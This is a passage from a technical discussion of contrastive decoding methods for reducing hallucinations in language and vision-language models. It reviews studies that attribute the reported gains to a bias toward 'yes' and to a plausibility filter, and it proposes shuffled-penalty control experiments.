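Even a reliable gain in this experiment wouldn't show that hallucinated words have lower stability in general. The layer score helps select which two layers to contrast, and those layers can differ in many other ways.

### Gains without useful information

Research on related methods shows how easily such gains can mislead. These methods contrast a vision-language model's output on the original input with its output on a worse one, such as a noisy picture, a misleading instruction or a reduced set of visual tokens. They share DoLa's subtraction and plausibility filter, but they don't contrast layers. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found two causes for these methods' success, neither of which involves recognising hallucinations.

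The noisy-picture method shifts answers towards "yes". On a balanced set of questions about whether an object is in a picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. The method raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already answered "yes" too often, the method lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. A crude rule that answers "yes" whenever the scores for "yes" and "no" are close reached 89.6% on the first set.

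The other cause is the filter, which removes any option with less than a tenth of the top option's probability. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling from these probabilities gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The filter's cutoff here is 9.12%, so it removes "yes" and the model always answers "no". On the hardest questions in a second dataset, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 75.1% with plain sampling, 76.4% with the noisy-picture method and 76.3% with the filter alone.

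Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, added stricter controls. On yes-or-no questions, adding the same constant to every "yes" score gave an accuracy of 86.9%, higher than greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods. For captions, they replaced the contrast with random noise that had a similar mean and spread. The share of captions with a hallucinated object was lowest with greedy decoding (50.0%), followed by the random noise (51.4%) and the noisy-picture method (57.2%).

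These findings apply only partly to DoLa. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding for open-ended TruthfulQA answers, StrategyQA and GSM8K, and the filter alone can't change greedy output because the top token always passes. The filter can affect the multiple-choice scores, though, because a token that fails it gets a score of −1,000. A single unlikely word is therefore enough to give an option a very low score. Scoring the options with the filter but without the subtraction would show how much of the MC1 gain comes from the filter.

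### A test of the disagreement term

A fair test would hold everything constant except the disagreement scores. For CoCoA, one would generate a single set of candidate phrases for each question and choose among them in four ways:

- by probability alone;
- by probability with the real disagreement penalty;
- by probability with the same penalties shuffled among phrases of equal length;
- by probability with a penalty based on final-layer confidence, such as a small top-two margin.

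The prompt, the filter and any repetition penalty would be the same in every version. The tester would set the penalty's strength and the layer range on one dataset, measure truthfulness on another, and compare the versions at equal refusal rates. If the real penalties did no better than the shuffled ones, disagreement would contain no useful information about which phrase is true. If they beat the shuffled ones but not the confidence penalty, the layers would add nothing to the ordinary output. The tester could run the same test on voting weighted by internal consistency, shuffling the weights among the sampled answers to a question.

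The equivalent for DoLa is to subtract an early prediction made for an unrelated question that ends in the same token. This keeps the size of the correction similar but removes any connection with the answer. The result with the embedding, which does not depend on the question, suggests that much of the original gain on LLaMA-7B would remain.

TruthfulQA's 817 questions are too few for such a test. Reliably detecting an effect as small as the 1.8 points that CoCoA's penalty added to truthfulness would require about 9,000 questions per version if each version answered different questions. Giving every version the same questions would reduce that number by an amount that depends on how often the versions' answers differ.
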